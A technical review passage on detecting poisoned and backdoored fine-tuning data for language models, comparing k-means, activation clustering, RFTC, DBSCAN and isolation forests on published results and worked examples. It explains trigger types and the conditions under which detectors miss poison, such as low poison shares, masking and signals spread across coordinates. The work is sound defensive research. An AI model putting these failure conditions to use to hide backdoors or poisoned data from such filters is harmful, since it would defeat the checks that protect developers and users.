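The user can also delete unusually tight clusters. The average distance to the centroid is 0.67 for the backdoor cluster and 2.1 for the other. This rule suits poisoned data that repeats the same response, but harmless data can also be repetitive. For example, 200 politely worded refusals would form a tight cluster. The rule also needs a minimum cluster size, because a cluster of one example has no spread.

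*GuardRAG* (2026) combines several such signs to filter the documents that a language model retrieves while answering a question. It scores each cluster by multiplying its similarity to the question by log(size + 1) and dividing by roughly the average distance to the centroid, then removes the cluster with the highest score. Larger clusters are more suspicious in this setting because coordinated poisoned documents can dominate a short list of results, but in a set of 10,000 training pairs, a large compact cluster is more likely to be a routine topic. The method has not been adapted to training data, which has no single question to compare against.

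The most reliable rule is probably to read some of the data. If a developer splits the 10,000 pairs of the running example into 50 clusters and reads 20 pairs from each, they read a tenth of the dataset. If the 200 harmful pairs form their own cluster, any sample from it will reveal them. But if they are spread evenly, with four in each cluster of 200, a sample of 20 misses all four about two times in three. Even when the reader finds one, deleting the whole cluster would also remove 196 harmless pairs.

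*TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this reading. The method filters pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns, for quality, and it uses a tree of nested clusters instead of k-means. Starting at the top of the tree, Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the quality of up to 100 text chunks from a cluster. If the average, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above an upper threshold, the method keeps the whole cluster. If it is below a lower threshold, α, the method discards the cluster. Otherwise, it repeats the process on the smaller clusters inside. Gemini had to rate fewer than 10% of the chunks. Gemma 3 models trained on the filtered text did 1% to 5% better on average, in relative terms, than models trained on unfiltered text.

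Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of the discarded text is no higher than

α + √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N),

where K is the number of clusters in the final division and N the number of chunks rated per cluster. For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and N = 100, the square root is 0.32, which is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1, and in practice they used narrower statistical intervals. The number of ratings stays small only if the tree contains a modest number of clusters that are mostly good or mostly bad. Poor web text seems to satisfy this, since ratings became more uniform lower in the tree. A few harmful pairs scattered over many good clusters would not, and the method would keep them because the average around them is high.

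### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known use of k-means against poisoned training data. It proposes a filter for classifiers, which are models that give each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier may give a poisoned example and an ordinary one the same label for different reasons. It recognises the usual features of the class in the ordinary example but responds to the trigger in the poisoned one, so its activations should differ between the two.

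The defender trains a classifier on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and groups them by label. Within each class, the defender reduces each example's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, and then runs k-means with k = 2.

Every class now has two clusters, whether or not it contains poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three ways to decide:

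- Exclusionary reclassification trains a new model without one cluster and asks it to label the missing examples. If l of them get the label they have in the dataset and p get the most common other label, the cluster is suspicious when l/p is below 1. For one class of handwritten digits, the ratio was 0.01 with poison and 15.18 without.
- Relative size flags a cluster that holds no more of the class than the defender thinks could be poison. Clean classes tended to split nearly in half, and at worst 70 to 30.
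- The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit. For each point it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the point's own cluster and b the average distance to the other. Most poisoned classes averaged at least 0.15 and clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found reclassification the most dependable, though it requires another round of training. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. The method depended heavily on the activations, since clustering the raw images gave an accuracy of only 58.6%. The method also separated the poison perfectly in a small sentiment classifier for film reviews, when 10% of the negative class was poison. This tested the method on text, but not on a language model that writes responses.

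### Data without class labels

Instruction data have no fixed list of labels, so a defender cannot sort the examples into classes where poisoned ones would be more concentrated. In a dataset of 10,000 examples in ten equal classes, 200 poisoned ones with the same false label would make up about 17% of that class. Without labels, they are 2% of the whole dataset. The defender also cannot use reclassification, because there is no label to compare with the new model's prediction.

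A language model's activations also contain more unrelated variation than a classifier's. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that their method works because a classifier doesn't need to learn the differences within a class, so the main division left is between poisoned and clean examples. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, k-means still separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones rather than separating the digits. A language model does need to learn such differences, because a programming question and a cooking question require different answers.

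Speech language models, which answer questions about a recording, provide some evidence of this. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained one to transcribe speech and to identify the speaker's gender, age and emotion. Its embeddings grouped mainly by task, with the backdoor as a secondary feature, and poisoned examples were not directly separable from clean ones.

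Early tests on code-completion language models were also discouraging. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song et al., 2020) tested activation clustering on a model based on GPT-2 and on an older design called Pythia. Even with examples from the attacker's own files, the defense had a false positive rate of 34% to 88%, with recall of 73% to 100%. In one GPT-2 test, the filter caught 86% of the poison and removed 81% of the clean files, which is only slightly better than deleting 81% of all files at random. At the best reported rates, 100% recall with 33.6% false positives, the filter would remove all 200 harmful pairs in the running example along with about 3,290 harmless ones, a precision of under 6%.

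These attacks repeated a particular insecure choice in a recognisable context. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) instead tested insecure code with no trigger, using three smaller models that turn descriptions into Python. Neither k-means with k = 2 nor hierarchical clustering reliably isolated the poisoned examples after either of two kinds of dimension reduction. A model is likely to process an insecure program much as it would a secure one that does the same job.

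### RFTC

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of k-means as a filter for language-model fine-tuning data. Its filter, RFTC, checks the responses for poison, on the grounds that a backdoor has to train the model to produce a particular output, however well the trigger is hidden.

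RFTC first compares each training response with the output of a reference model, a model for the same task with less than a tenth as many parameters as the one to be fine-tuned. It splits the response into sentences and computes the percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences that also occur in the reference output. If any sentence scores below 10%, RFTC treats the training pair as suspicious. Scoring sentence by sentence prevents a long, correct answer from masking one inserted line.

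The filter then turns the suspicious responses into weighted word-count vectors and runs k-means on them. It chooses k, up to ten, by the elbow rule, which picks the point where adding another cluster stops reducing J by much. Finally, it applies an extreme form of the tight-cluster rule, treating the cluster with the largest average distance to its centroid as clean and deleting all the others.

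Chen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. In the main tests, RFTC removed 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate that rounded to zero. Attack success rates fell from 80–99% to zero. GraCeFul, the gradient filter that had caught nearly all the poisoned examples in its own paper's tests, did much worse here. On a sample of one translation dataset, it removed only 34% of the poisoned examples in one attack, which still succeeded 87% of the time.

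They also measured k-means without the reference model, on 10,000 translation pairs. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Type of trigger | Share of poison | k-means alone | RFTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1% | 99.7% / 23.2% | 65.4% / 0% |
| Rare word | 2% | 65.9% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Rare word | 5% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.4% / 0% |
| Word combination | 1% | 67.8% / 23.5% | 98.7% / 0% |
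| Word combination | 2% | 33.1% / 0% | 98.7% / 0% |
| Word combination | 5% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.3% / 0% |
| Sentence structure | 1% | 99.0% / 43.8% | 99.0% / 0% |
| Sentence structure | 2% | 98.5% / 0% | 98.5% / 0% |
| Sentence structure | 5% | 98.8% / 0% | 98.4% / 0% |

k-means works without the reference model when 5% of the data is poisoned, but at 1% it deletes between a quarter and nearly half of the clean data on its own. The reference model helps mainly by raising the proportion of poison in the data that k-means receives. It flagged all the poisoned pairs and about 15% of the clean ones, so a set with 1% poison became a smaller set with about 6%.

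Several of the low recalls are close to one third or two thirds. The word attacks used three triggers, each with its own inserted sentence, so k-means probably found one or two of the three groups and left the rest with the clean data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say GraCeFul fails partly because it allows for only one group of poison. Even RFTC missed about a third of the poison in one setting.

Both stages depend on the kind of data. A translation has a limited number of good versions, so a clean response usually shares some phrases with the reference output. An open request, such as one for a short story, has many good answers, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is much harder to judge there. The inserted sentences were also identical within each group, which is ideal for clustering by word counts. Harmful answers on 200 subjects would vary more and might fall in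 the loosest cluster, which RFTC keeps. In an instruction dataset, RFTC might also delete safety refusals, which are repetitive and share few words with a reference model's attempt to answer.

### A thousand clusters of speech commands

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used k-means to defend a classifier of one-second spoken commands. They trained an encoder on the recordings without using the labels and divided the 85,511 embeddings into 1,000 clusters. They then deleted every recording whose label differed from the most common one in its cluster, rather than looking for a poisoned cluster. A recording that sounds like its neighbours but has a different label is probably mislabelled.

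This removed 99.6% of the poison and 7.4% of the clean data, and the attack success rate fell from 99.75% to 1.72%. The researchers then used the surviving labels to find directions that separate the classes better and clustered again, which lowered the rate to 0.25%. In the same test, activation clustering removed 24% of the clean data but only 4% of the poison.

The filter deleted less of both the poisoned and the clean data as the number of clusters increased, until the results levelled off at around 1,000 clusters.

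When the trigger sound was louder, the defence removed only 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. This is likely because the loud sound dominated the embeddings, so the poisoned recordings formed their own clusters, in which the false label was the majority. Any rule that trusts the majority label in a cluster could fail in the same way. The method also needs labels, so it cannot run on instruction data without a substitute, such as a measure of whether a response differs from the responses to similar prompts.

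### Where k-means breaks down

No value of k is a safe default. In the eight-point example, the lowest possible J is 150 with one cluster, 30 with two, 10 with three and 6 with four, so the elbow could be at two or three. The choice of k also affects how well the removal rules work. With 50 clusters, the 10,000 pairs of the running example average 200 to a cluster, so a group of 200 harmful pairs would not look small. With 1,000 clusters, k-means might split the same group into 20 clusters of average size.

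Small groups are hard to isolate because splitting a large one often reduces J more. Let the harmless points form a single bell-shaped cloud of standard deviation σ in its widest direction. Put a share p of the data together at a distance δ from the cloud's centre, in some other direction. With k = 2, halving the cloud lowers J by about (2/π)(1 − p)nσ², where n is the number of points. A separate centroid for the harmful group lowers J by p(1 − p)nδ². k-means therefore favours isolating the harmful group only if

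pδ² > (2/π)σ².

For k-means to separate a group that makes up p = 2% of the data, the group must be more than 5.6 standard deviations from the main cloud. At p = 10%, it must be more than 2.5 away. A larger k helps because each further split of the cloud reduces within-cluster variance by less.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) measured how the share of poisoned images affects detection in image classifiers in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. The table shows their results for activation clustering on handwritten digits. The last column gives the probability that the filter ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

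| Share of the class that is poison | Recall | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.63 |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.76 |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.96 |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 1.00 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 55.0% | 0% | 0.00 |

When less than about 10% of the images are poisoned, k-means usually fails to separate them from the clean ones. At 35.9%, it separates them almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster is too large for the size rule to flag. At 55%, the clean images form the smaller cluster, and the ranking is exactly backwards.

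k-means also favours round clusters of similar width, because it minimises squared distance. It may therefore cut a long, thin cloud of harmless pairs in two and attach a nearby harmful group to one end. Irrelevant coordinates make this worse by adding directions in which the harmless data vary. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) addresses this for image classifiers by choosing the coordinates first. The method uses training loss to pick a small set of examples that look poisoned, finds the activations that differ most from those of apparently clean examples, and adds these up into a single score. It then splits the scores into two groups and repeats the process eight times with a growing clean set. In tests on a standard image dataset, mostly with 5% of the data poisoned, average recall was 99.95%, with 0.06% false positives.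 The method needs a model that has already trained on the poisoned data.

Outliers pull centroids toward them because the distances are squared. In the example, E moved the first centroid from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which raised the distance scores of A and C from 1.4 to 2.2. A more extreme outlier can end up in a cluster of its own. If E were at (1, 13), the lowest J for two clusters would come from separating E from all the other points and grouping the backdoor examples with the ordinary questions.

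A variant called k-means-- reduces this problem by setting aside a fixed number of the farthest points in each round before it updates the centroids. With one point set aside, E would be excluded and the first centroid would return to (1, 1). *Clustering with Outlier Removal* (2018) describes it as the only method of its kind that is practical for large datasets, but notes that it still assumes round clusters. The user must also specify the number of outliers. The method also doesn't help detect harmful examples that are numerous enough to have their own centroid, such as F, G and H, because they would still be close to it.

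Density-based methods use neither centroids nor a fixed k. DBSCAN, the best known, counts the neighbours of each point within a chosen radius. Points with enough neighbours are core points. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, which can have any shape, and points that are not within the radius of any core point are outliers. With a radius of 2.5 and a minimum of three points, counting the point itself, DBSCAN would put A to D in one cluster and F to H in another, and mark E as an outlier.

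Guo and colleagues use DBSCAN in their filter. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the filter caught 99% of the poison with about 5% false positives, while activation clustering caught 10% of the poison. Part of this improvement comes from their test for poisoned clusters, which requires a classifier and some clean examples of each class. CUBE, which stopped a backdoor in the language model Llama-2-7B, uses a relative of DBSCAN called HDBSCAN, according to *GradSentry*. But density-based methods still need a rule for which clusters to delete, and DBSCAN applies one radius to the whole dataset. If that radius suits a crowded topic such as Python questions, the few harmless pairs in Finnish may all be marked as outliers.

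## Isolation forests as a filter

k-means and DBSCAN both work from the distances between points. An isolation forest doesn't use distances. It cuts the data at random places until every point is alone and counts the cuts that each point needed. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008). They reasoned that anomalies are few and different, so a random cut is likely to separate one early. Most earlier detectors built a profile of the normal data first and then looked for points that did not fit it. The forest has no such profile, so nobody has to specify what an ordinary coding question looks like.

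### Building a tree

A forest is a collection of trees. To build one tree, the program works as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data.
2. Pick a coordinate at random from those in which the points still differ.
3. Pick a split value at random between the lowest and highest values of that coordinate.
4. Send the points below the split value to one side and the rest to the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on each side until every point is alone or the tree reaches its height limit.

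*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey by Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), gives the usual defaults as 100 trees with 256 points per tree. The original paper limits the height of each tree to log₂ of the subsample size, according to Weka (2013), an open-source toolkit with its own version of the method. A tree of 256 points therefore has at most 8 levels of cuts. Stopping there loses little because only points with short paths are of interest.

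The eight pairs from the k-means example can form a small isolation tree. A to D are ordinary coding questions at the corners of a square, E (1, 6) is an openly harmful request, and F, G and H, at (8, 2), (9, 2) and (10, 2), are backdoor examples. Suppose the first cut is on the second coordinate at 4.5, which isolates E. The next cut, on the first coordinate at 5, separates the coding questions from the backdoor examples. A cut at 8.4 then isolates F, and one more separates G from H. Isolating A to D takes two more rounds of cuts. E therefore has a path length of 1, F has a path length of 3, and the other six pairs have a path length of 4.

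Another tree could look different, because the first cut isolates E only one time in three. To isolate E, the program has to pick the second coordinate and then a value between 2 and 6. A single tree is a poor detector, so the method averages over many trees.

### From paths to scores

To score a pair, the program sends it down every tree, whether or not the pair was in that tree's subsample, and counts the cuts it passes. If the pair ends in a group of m points that the height limit left undivided, the program adds c(m), an estimate of the cuts still needed. The result is the path length h(x), and E[h(x)] is its average over the trees. The score is

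s = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n,

where n is the number of points per tree and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, roughly ln(i) + 0.577. The formula for c(n) comes from computer science, where it gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a data structure of the same shape. Here it is the typical path in a tree of n points, so dividing by it makes scores from different subsample sizes comparable.

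For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.118, so c is 2 × 6.118 − 1.992, or about 10.24. A pair with an average path of 6 scores 2^(−6/10.24), or about 0.67. An average path of 10.24 gives a score of 0.5, and longer paths give lower scores.

With only eight points, we can calculate the average over every tree the program could build. Each tree here uses all eight points and has no height limit, and c(8) is 3.44.

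| Pair | Kind | Average path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | openly harmful | 2.21 | 0.64 |
| A | ordinary | 3.20 | 0.52 |
| C | ordinary | 3.29 | 0.52 |
| H | backdoor | 3.29 | 0.52 |
| F | backdoor | 3.72 | 0.47 |
| B | ordinary | 3.78 | 0.47 |
| G | backdoor | 3.98 | 0.45 |
| D | ordinary | 4.09 | 0.44 |

E stands out clearly. After E, the forest does no better than the distance-to-centroid rule, because both remove A and C before any backdoor example.

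A high score is not a probability of harm, and perfectly regular data can produce one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derive the exact expected path for points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ on a single coordinate:

E[h(xᵢ)] = Σ_{j=2..i} (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σ_{j=i+1..n} (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Each term belongs to one gap between neighbouring points, and equals the probability that the tree cuts that gap before another cut separates it from xᵢ. If 256 points are evenly spaced, the terms become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A point in the middle then has an expected path of about 10.9 and a score of 0.48, while the two end points have a path of 6.1 and a score of 0.66. The end points score higher only because of their position. This matters less in an embedding with many coordinates, because few pairs are extreme in many of them at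 once, but harmless pairs on the fringe of a dataset still tend to get higher scores.

The formula holds only for one coordinate. Zheng and colleagues show that it fails, by a small margin, for four nearly collinear points in two dimensions, and they doubt that an exact general version exists.

### Masking and swamping

The backdoor examples in the table illustrate masking, in which outliers hide one another. A simpler example has four ordinary pairs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one coordinate and a harmful pair at 10. By the formula, the harmful pair has an expected path of 1.34, and the next shortest is 2.53, for the pair at 0. After two near-copies of the harmful pair are added at 10.1 and 10.2, the three harmful pairs have expected paths between 2.80 and 3.32. The pair at 0 now has the shortest path, 2.55, so the forest ranks an ordinary pair as the most suspicious of the seven.

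Zheng and colleagues show that masking gets worse quickly as a group of outliers grows. For a forest built on all the data, with the group at one end of a single coordinate, the gap needed to detect every member grows with the square of the group's size, so a group twice as large has to be about four times as far away. The forest can still detect small groups. In their trials on sets of 20 random points, it caught every group at the edge, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a point by its average distance to its k closest neighbours, could miss one when k was too small.

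They also found that a lone outlier in a gap between two clusters is harder to detect than one at the edge, and that the more ordinary points there are, the wider the gap must be for the outlier to be detected. A harmful pair halfway between the cooking questions and the tax questions is in such a gap.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which the forest flags harmless points. It tends to happen when harmless points lie close to outliers, which makes the two hard to separate. In a coding dataset, a question about securing a laptop may be near a request for spyware, so most cuts that separate the spyware request from the rest of the data also separate the question.

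Subsampling reduces both problems, according to Liu, Ting and Zhou and *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025). In the running example, 200 of the 10,000 pairs are harmful, so a subsample of 256 contains about 5 of them. Suppose the 200 form a tight group that three cuts separate from everything else. In a tree of all 10,000 pairs, splitting up the group takes about c(200) = 9.8 further cuts, and its members score about 0.60. In a tree of 256, it takes about c(5) = 2.6 further cuts, and they score about 0.69. A lone pair isolated by three cuts in the smaller tree would score 0.82, so subsampling recovers part of the signal lost to masking. This is an advantage over k-means, which would need a centroid in the right place to find the same group.

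Subsampling reduces swamping because a subsample contains fewer of the harmless points that crowd the outliers, so the trees need fewer cuts to separate the two. It does little for a harmless pair right beside a harmful one, because most trees are built without either pair and usually send both down the same path.

Subsampling also makes harmless minorities stand out just as much as harmful ones. If the dataset contained 200 cooking questions in Finnish, each subsample would include about 5, and they would score as high as a harmful group of the same size, shape and distance. Cao and colleagues recommend trying subsample sizes from 2 to 1,024 instead of relying on the default. Without labels, one option is to choose the size that gives the most stable scores. This assumes that outliers are rare and most scores should be alike, and it does not test whether the outliers are harmful.

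### Ten coordinates out of 768

Small text encoders commonly produce 768 numbers per text. Suppose a harmful pair looks ordinary in 758 of them and unusual in the other 10. Each cut uses one random coordinate, so the probability that a path of 8 cuts touches at least one of the 10 is

1 − (758/768)⁸ ≈ 0.10.

In about 90 trees out of 100, therefore, the forest scores the pair using only irrelevant coordinates. Even if every cut on a relevant coordinate isolated the pair at once, its average path would fall only from 10.24 to about 9.7, and its score would rise from 0.50 to 0.52. The scores of ordinary pairs probably differ by more than that. Building 1,000 trees would measure the difference more precisely but not increase it.

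Distance from the centre can work better than an isolation forest here. Suppose that all 768 coordinates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that the harmful pair is shifted by 5 in each of the ten. Ordinary pairs are then about 27.7 from the centre, give or take 0.7, while the harmful pair is about 31.9 away. A distance rule combines all ten shifts, whereas each split in a forest uses only one randomly chosen coordinate. In real embeddings, the coordinates are correlated and ordinary distances vary more than in this example.

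Liu, Ting and Zhou nevertheless report that the forest works well in high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant attributes. This can be true when an outlier has extreme values on one or two attributes, as it might in a table of bank transactions, but text embeddings spread information more evenly across their dimensions.

The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of coordinates first. If 50 coordinates remain, including all ten relevant ones, the chance that a path splits on at least one of the ten rises to 83%. If the reduction combines the ten into a single direction, the chance is 15%, but the shift along that direction is about 3.2 times as large, so a single split there is more likely to isolate the pair. PCA may also discard a rare group's signal altogether.

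Kurtosis detects rare groups better than variance does. It measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values, and excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve. The group in the earlier PCA calculation, 2% of the data at three standard deviations from the rest, raised the variance by only 18% but raises the excess kurtosis to about 1.0. In a clean sample of 10,000 pairs, chance seldom moves excess kurtosis by more than 0.1. A user could therefore build the trees only on the coordinates with the highest kurtosis. This fails if the same total shift is spread evenly over ten coordinates, because the group then shifts by only 0.95 standard deviations in each, and the excess kurtosis of about 0.01 is too small to distinguish from noise. High kurtosis can also come from harmless data with heavy tails.

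### Slanted cuts, random networks and isolation kernels

Some variants change the cuts instead of the data. An ordinary cut uses only one coordinate, so it can miss a pair that is unusual only in combination. Suppose Python questions cluster around (0, 10) and cooking questions around (10, 0). A pair at (10, 10) resembles the cooking questions in the first coordinate and the Python questions in the second. If a tree's subsample lacks this pair, a cut between the clusters leaves it on the same side as one of them, and it still matches that cluster in one coordinate. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the standard forest gives unexpectedly low scores to such empty corners, which earlier researchers had called ghost regions.

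Extended isolation forests use slanted cuts. At each step the program draws a random direction, computes a weighted sum of all the coordinates along it, and cuts at a random value of that sum. This weakens the bias towards the axes, though Xu and colleagues found that the scores still varied unevenly across the space. In high dimensions, however, each slanted cut picks up only a little of the signal. In the example with ten shifts of 5, the total shift is 15.8, but along a random direction in 768 dimensions it typically amounts to only 0.57 standard deviations. An ordinary cut picks up a full shift of 5 about 1% of the time and nothing otherwise.

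Slanted cuts are also straight, so they have trouble isolating outliers surrounded by ordinary points, such as Xu and colleagues' example of a few anomalies inside a ring of normal points. Their deep isolation forest passes the data through many small neural networks with random, untrained weights. Each network bends the space differently, and in some of the new spaces the anomalies lie off to one side, where a few ordinary cuts isolate them. The method also uses how far a point lies from each split value, not only which side it is on. It outperformed the standard and extended forests on tables, graphs and time series. However, the random networks add no information about harm, because they only recombine what is already in the embedding, including subject and style as much as anything harmful.

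Another family replaces the trees with nearest neighbours. iNNE, one of the detectors in the survey by Cao and colleagues, draws a subsample and puts a sphere around each of its points, reaching as far as the nearest other point in the subsample. Spheres are therefore small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. A pair outside every sphere gets the maximum score of 1. A pair inside one gets

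1 − (radius of the neighbour's sphere) / (radius of its own sphere),

where the neighbour is the nearest subsampled point to the sphere's centre. This compares each region with its surroundings, so a uniformly sparse topic need not look suspicious.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on two artificial datasets, choosing the best settings for each. On the first, the standard forest had a ranking score of 0.98, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, was only 0.46. iNNE scored 1 on both measures. A high ranking score therefore does not guarantee good precision when outliers are rare.

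The isolation kernel uses the same idea to measure similarity. One version draws a small random sample of pairs, assigns every pair in the dataset to the closest sampled pair, and repeats this many times. The similarity of two pairs is the share of repetitions in which both were assigned to the same sampled pair. Sampled pairs tend to be closer together in dense regions, so two pairs a given distance apart count as less similar there than in a sparse region. An outlier is a pair with low average similarity to the whole dataset. The kernel avoids DBSCAN's single radius. It may also suit text embeddings better than trees do, because it uses the distance between whole vectors and does not depend on splitting on the right coordinate. But if subject and format dominate those distances, they also dominate the kernel.

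An extension of the kernel compares whole sets of points to find unusual ones. Cao and colleagues describe its use on the paths of moving objects and on stretches of time series. For fine-tuning data, each set might contain everything one contributor submitted. The method could then flag a contributor whose examples look ordinary individually but form an unusual mix, though this use is untested.

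### Tests on images, network traffic and sensors

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tested isolation forests as a filter for poisoned training data in image classifiers that learn one task after another. The poison made the classifiers forget an earlier task. It consisted of either images from the earlier task with false labels or images from the current task with correct labels and changes too small to notice. Each test poisoned 1% of the data and let the filter remove between 1% and 5% of the dataset. A user chooses this share with the forest's contamination setting.

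The researchers ran the forest on raw pixels, on the activations of a network's second-to-last layer, and on the output of t-SNE, a method that compresses data into a few dimensions for plotting. The table gives recall when the filter removed 1% or 5% of the data.

| Data | Embedding | False labels | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s | Raw pixels | 51.2% / 76.7% | 0% / 6.6% |
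| Handwritten 0s and 1s | Activations | 48.1% / 81.7% | 0% / 6.8% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s | t-SNE | 91.3% / 98.4% | 1.5% / 7.6% |
| Photographs | Raw pixels | 2.6% / 11.6% | 0% / 4.0% |
| Photographs | Activations | 31.3% / 59.4% | 0.5% / 2.6% |
| Photographs | t-SNE | 1.5% / 10.3% | 0% / 3.7% |

Removing 5% of the images at random would catch 5% of the poison, so the forest was close to useless against the small changes in every embedding. The activations did sometimes contain enough information to detect such changes. On the photographs, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data, used the same activations and caught 57.7% of the subtly altered images when removing 5% of all images.

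The results against false labels depended mainly on the embedding. A standard handwritten digit has 784 pixels, about as many coordinates as a small text encoder produces, and compressing them with t-SNE raised the forest's recall from 51% to 91% at the tightest budget. This fits the arithmetic on high dimensions. But on photographs, t-SNE evidently lost the information that distinguished the poison, and only the activations were much use. The forest was not consistently better or worse than a rule that removes the points farthest from the centre of their class, which is closely related to the k-means distance rule. At a 5% budget, the distance rule caught 98.5% of the falsely labelled digits from raw pixels, compared with 76.7% for the forest. After t-SNE, the distance rule caught 64.4% and the forest caught 98.4%.

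The budget also determines precision. When the filter removed 1% of the digits, recall was 91.3%, which means about 91% of the removed images were poisoned. At the 5% budget, recall was slightly higher, but only about one in five removed images was poisoned.

The falsely labelled images resemble harmful questions mixed into a narrow task, since they come from a different source than the images around them. The small changes are closer to safety-degrading examples, which look like the rest of the dataset. If that comparison holds for text, the forest would be much more useful for filtering out the harmful questions than the safety-degrading examples.

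Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, used an isolation forest on network traffic from a botnet dataset in which 1% of the training data was poisoned. The forest was trained on a clean subset and then scored the poisoned data. Training on clean data avoids masking, because no harmful group is present when the forest makes its cuts. Someone with a trusted older dataset could do the same with new fine-tuning data, but the forest would also flag every legitimate new topic. The defence that Severi develops later in the dissertation uses density-based clustering on a selected subset of the features and scores the clusters repeatedly. Selecting features first is one way to avoid the problem of irrelevant coordinates.

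In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) used language models to embed sensor readings instead of text. They fed readings from servers, a pump and two water systems into GPT-2, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B. They turned each time step directly into an input vector, joined the model's output vectors for each window of time steps, reduced the result to 512 dimensions with PCA, and ran an isolation forest of 100 trees. They fitted the forest on the same data that it scored, including the anomalies, as one would in a training-data filter.

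The models' features worked better than the same input vectors before the model processed them, raising the average ranking score by up to about 0.2. Surprisingly, models with random weights often did as well or better. On data from a water treatment plant, the forest's ranking score averaged 0.63 with the trained Mistral and 0.68 with a randomised one. Qwen2 was the exception, averaging 0.66 on the server data with trained weights and 0.56 with random ones. The smallest Qwen2 model also beat versions about fourteen times its size by 0.07 to 0.08 with the two better encodings of the readings. On the water distribution data, all four trained models averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing, so the forest tended to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal readings.

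Hermary and colleagues conclude that the architecture contributed more than anything the models had learned from language. That is probably specific to sensor readings, which these models had never seen in this form, and training should matter far more with text. But the result shows that a better anomaly score doesn't prove that an embedding encodes the meaning of the data.

These three studies provide evidence about the detector and its dependence on the embedding, but none of them filtered fine-tuning text, so their recall figures in particular should not be applied to language models.

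### Running cost compared with k-means

Isolation forests were proposed partly because they are fast. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2011), a doctoral thesis by the method's first author, attributes this speed to the absence of any distance or density calculation. Scoring the 10,000 pairs in the running example takes at most 8 million comparisons of one number with another (10,000 pairs × 100 trees × 8 comparisons per tree), regardless of the number of coordinates. Building the trees takes little additional work because each contains only 256 pairs, and memory use is small because the 100 trees have at most about 51,000 nodes in total.

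k-means compares every pair with every centroid in every coordinate. With 50 clusters and 768 coordinates, one round takes 10,000 × 50 × 768, or 384 million, multiplications. Twenty rounds take 7.7 billion, and users usually repeat the whole process from several sets of seeds. An extended forest loses most of the standard forest's advantage, because each slanted cut uses all 768 coordinates, which brings the total to about 6 billion.

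For a fine-tuning dataset, these differences hardly matter, because an ordinary computer can finish either job in seconds to minutes. Embedding 10,000 pairs of 300 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 42 quadrillion operations, millions of times as many as k-means. Once the embeddings exist, a user can run both detectors, and several versions of each, with little extra computation.

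## Setting the cut-off and combining the two filters

An isolation forest ranks the 10,000 pairs of the running example from most to least unusual. k-means can do the same once the user has a rule for scoring points or clusters. Neither ranking shows where the harmful pairs end, so the user has to decide how far down the list to delete.

Suppose the cut-off gives a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter removes 160 of the 200 harmful pairs and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Precision is 160/650, or about 25%, and 40 harmful pairs stay in the data.

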